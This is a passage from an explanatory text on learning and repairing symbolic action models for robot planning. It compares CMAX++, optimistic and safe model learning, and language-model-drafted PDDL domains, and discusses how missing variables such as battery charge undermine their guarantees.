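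*CMAX++* (Vemula, Bagnell and Likhachev, 2020) deals with this by recording what a flagged step leads to. The step's estimated cost is its own cost plus the estimated cost from wherever the robot actually arrived. A step whose result differs from the prediction can then stay in the plan if it works well. On ten simulated tracks with icy patches, CMAX completed 200 laps on two tracks and CMAX++ on all ten. In five tasks where an arm had to lift a heavy object onto a taller table, CMAX completed all 20 repetitions in one task and CMAX++ in all five. The average number of steps CMAX++ took fell from about 17 to 11.

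The guarantee for CMAX++ requires that the original model never overestimate the cost of reaching the goal. A model that leaves out ice meets this requirement, because ice only makes the journey harder. A model with a needless precondition can violate it. For example, if the model requires the robot to have a key before recharging, it predicts a longer journey than the robot needs, and the planner may never try the shorter one.

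### Optimistic and safe models

A program can build a model from experience instead of starting with a person's, but it then has to make assumptions about actions it has not tried. In *Optimistic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning Using Symbolic Model Estimates*, Sreedharan and Katz (2023) assume that an action works until there is evidence against it. In the initial model, every action has no preconditions and makes every fact true, so any single action appears to reach the goal. The agent tries the plans this model produces and removes the assumptions that turn out to be false.

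*Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models* (Stern and Juba, 2017) takes the opposite policy and permits an action only where past observations prove that it will work. *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* (Juba, Le and Stern, 2021) describes the procedure. Every action starts with all possible conditions, including contradictory ones, and no effects. Each time the program observes an action, it drops any condition that was false before the action and adds each changed fact to the action's effects.

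The following table shows both kinds of learning for `open_door`, if the environment reports a failed attempt as a failure:

| Attempt | What the optimistic model requires | What the safe model requires |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | Nothing | The impossible |
| Yellow key, uncharged: fails | Some fact that was false, such as `holding(red)` or `charged` | The impossible, as it learns from actions that worked |
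| Red key, uncharged: works | `holding(red)` | The red key, no charge, the starting room, a shut door and every other fact as it was |
| Red key, charged: works | `holding(red)` | The same, except that charge no longer matters |

After these attempts, neither model would have the robot take the yellow key to the door. The optimistic model still allows the robot to open the door from the far side, but the safe model does not, because no observation shows that this works. *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (2024) calls the safe model's property soundness and the optimistic model's property completeness. A sound model allows only plans that work but may miss some, while a complete model allows every plan that works but may also allow some that don't.

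Sreedharan and Katz prove that their method finds a route to the goal if one exists, provided that the environment is deterministic and finite and the planner always finds a plan when the current model allows one. They also offer a version that generalises across objects. A person marks, for instance, picking up the red block and picking up the green block as the same kind of action, so that a lesson about one applies to the other. The table gives the number of problems in which each method reached the goal:

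| Domain | Q-learning | Optimistic model | With generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Scheduling elevators | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Carrying objects | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| MiniGrid | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

Most of the improvement comes from the user's grouping of the actions, so it again depends on what the user believes. A user who thinks any key opens the door would mark opening it with the yellow key and opening it with the red key as the same action. A failure with the yellow key could then count against the red one.

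The choice between the two kinds of model depends on the consequences of a mistake. Sreedharan and Katz point out that optimistic models suit an agent that can restart in a simulator, while safe models suit one that might get stuck or cause harm.

### Does the safe-model guarantee survive a missing fluent?

Juba and colleagues call a learned model M′ safe with respect to the real model M if, for every state s and action a,

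pre_M′(a) ⊆ s implies pre_M(a) ⊆ s and a_M′(s) = a_M(s)

Here a_M(s) is the state that results from taking action a in s according to M. Whenever the learned model permits an action, the action is really available and has exactly the predicted result, so every plan made with the learned model works. The procedure also finds the least restrictive of the safe models consistent with the same observations. In tests on twelve standard planning domains, Juba and colleagues recovered the real model from at most two example runs.

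The proof assumes that actions have fixed results, that the program observes every fact, and that each action's preconditions and effects are plain lists of facts. *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* (Mordoch, Scala and colleagues, 2024) relaxes the last assumption. In its example, a flu medicine causes an allergic reaction only in patients with a rare blood type. The paper proves that learning such effects safely can take an exponential number of examples unless there is a limit on how many facts can jointly trigger an effect. The method still requires noise-free observation of every fact.

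The proof of the guarantee is valid, but it assumes a real model in which the listed facts determine the result, and no such model exists when a relevant fluent is missing. If the records have no entry for blood type and all the observed patients recovered, the learned model permits the medicine for everyone. In the household, suppose that every robot in the records recharged before going through the door, but the model has no fluent for charge. The learned model then requires only that the door be open, and the first plan may strand the robot.

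If the records also include a stranded robot, the program finds a contradiction. Starting from the same labels, the action `pass_through_door` made `at-final-room` true once and left it false another time, so `at-final-room` must be an effect of the action and also cannot be one. This contradiction is useful evidence that something is missing. But Stern and Juba's program learns from successfully executed plans, which would not include the stranded robot. The more careful the people who produced the records were, the less likely the records are to contain such a contradiction.

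The battery causes a different problem for an optimistic learner. After one failure at the open door, it infers that `pass_through_door` requires some fact that was false at the time. It then stops planning to use the door from that symbolic state, although the robot could get through after recharging. If there is no other route, the method can miss the solution its theorem guarantees, because the theorem also assumes that the vocabulary fully describes the environment.

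### Models written by language models

A language model can draft a planning model in minutes. Validation with a planner catches formal faults in the draft, such as inconsistent names, but the content can also be wrong. In tests of UniDomain, a 2025 system that uses language models to build PDDL models for robots, 39% of the failed domains lacked an action. This figure covers only the failures, so it isn't an estimate of how often a new draft will lack one.

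UniDomain refines its drafts by generating test problems and checking them. These tests are good at exposing a missing action, because a problem that should have a solution then has none. Leaving out a resource such as a battery doesn't cause this failure, because adding the resource to a model can only rule out plans. The smaller household model would pass a test that required a route to the green cell, since the planner immediately finds its two-step plan.

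A test could reveal the omission by giving the planner a robot with too little charge and checking that it finds no plan. But nobody can write this test if the draft's vocabulary has no term for charge, and a program that generates tests from the draft will use the same vocabulary. A language model that reviews the finished plans has a better chance, because its training data includes the fact that robots have batteries, and it may flag that this one never recharges. Any conclusion that the battery is too small for this house would still be a guess.

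Running the plan on the robot is a stronger test because the real battery runs down even if the model has no symbol for it.

### What evidence each repair needs

Correcting an effect is the easiest repair, because the model already contains both the action and the fact. If actions have fixed results, one clear mismatch is enough to show that an effect is wrong. If results vary, the program must repeat the action enough times to tell a wrong effect from an unlucky attempt.

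To add an action, the agent must get past the obstacle at least once, through exploration or a demonstration, and then do so often enough to learn a policy. It also needs failures, or at least attempts from varied situations, to learn the action's preconditions. Finally, it must be able to tell from the existing labels that the obstacle is gone. SPOTTER could do this because the model already had a fluent for a blocked door.

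The first sign that the model needs a new variable is that the same action from the same symbolic state has different results. Chance could also explain this, so the program has to find something in the robot's detailed state or history that separates the successes from the failures, such as a battery reading or a record of whether the robot had visited the dock.

With few attempts, an irrelevant feature can seem to explain the failures. Suppose that three of six attempts succeed and the program considers 100 irrelevant features, each true in three attempts at random. Each has a 1 in 10 chance of perfectly separating the successes from the failures, so about ten will. If instead ten of 20 attempts succeed and each feature is true in ten attempts at random, the chance for each is 1 in 92,378. The robot can find the right variable only if it fails many times, which is a problem when each failure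 leaves it stranded.

Adding a variable also requires other repairs. Once the smaller household model has a fluent for charge, a person or program must specify which actions use charge and add an action for recharging. Sreedharan and Katz chose to ask people for the symbols because people may not understand those that a program invents. A user who sees a variable called `x17` in a goal or precondition cannot tell whether that goal or precondition is right, even though a planner can use it.

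### Whether anyone cares about the variable

Suppose the robot has done all this for the household's backup battery, and its model now predicts exactly how much charge a visit to the second dock drains. Suppose also that two households have identical batteries, but one keeps its battery for power cuts and the other intends to throw it away. The dock drains both batteries by the same amount, and the robot receives the same reward for reaching the green cell in either house. Any record of states, actions and rewards is therefore equally likely in both houses, so the robot can't use it to tell them apart, however long the record is.

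People's behavior is a separate source of evidence. If the household tops up the backup battery after every delivery, it probably values the charge, though the robot has to assume something about why people act as they do to infer this. But once the model has a symbol for the backup charge, the robot can at least ask about it before using the second dock.
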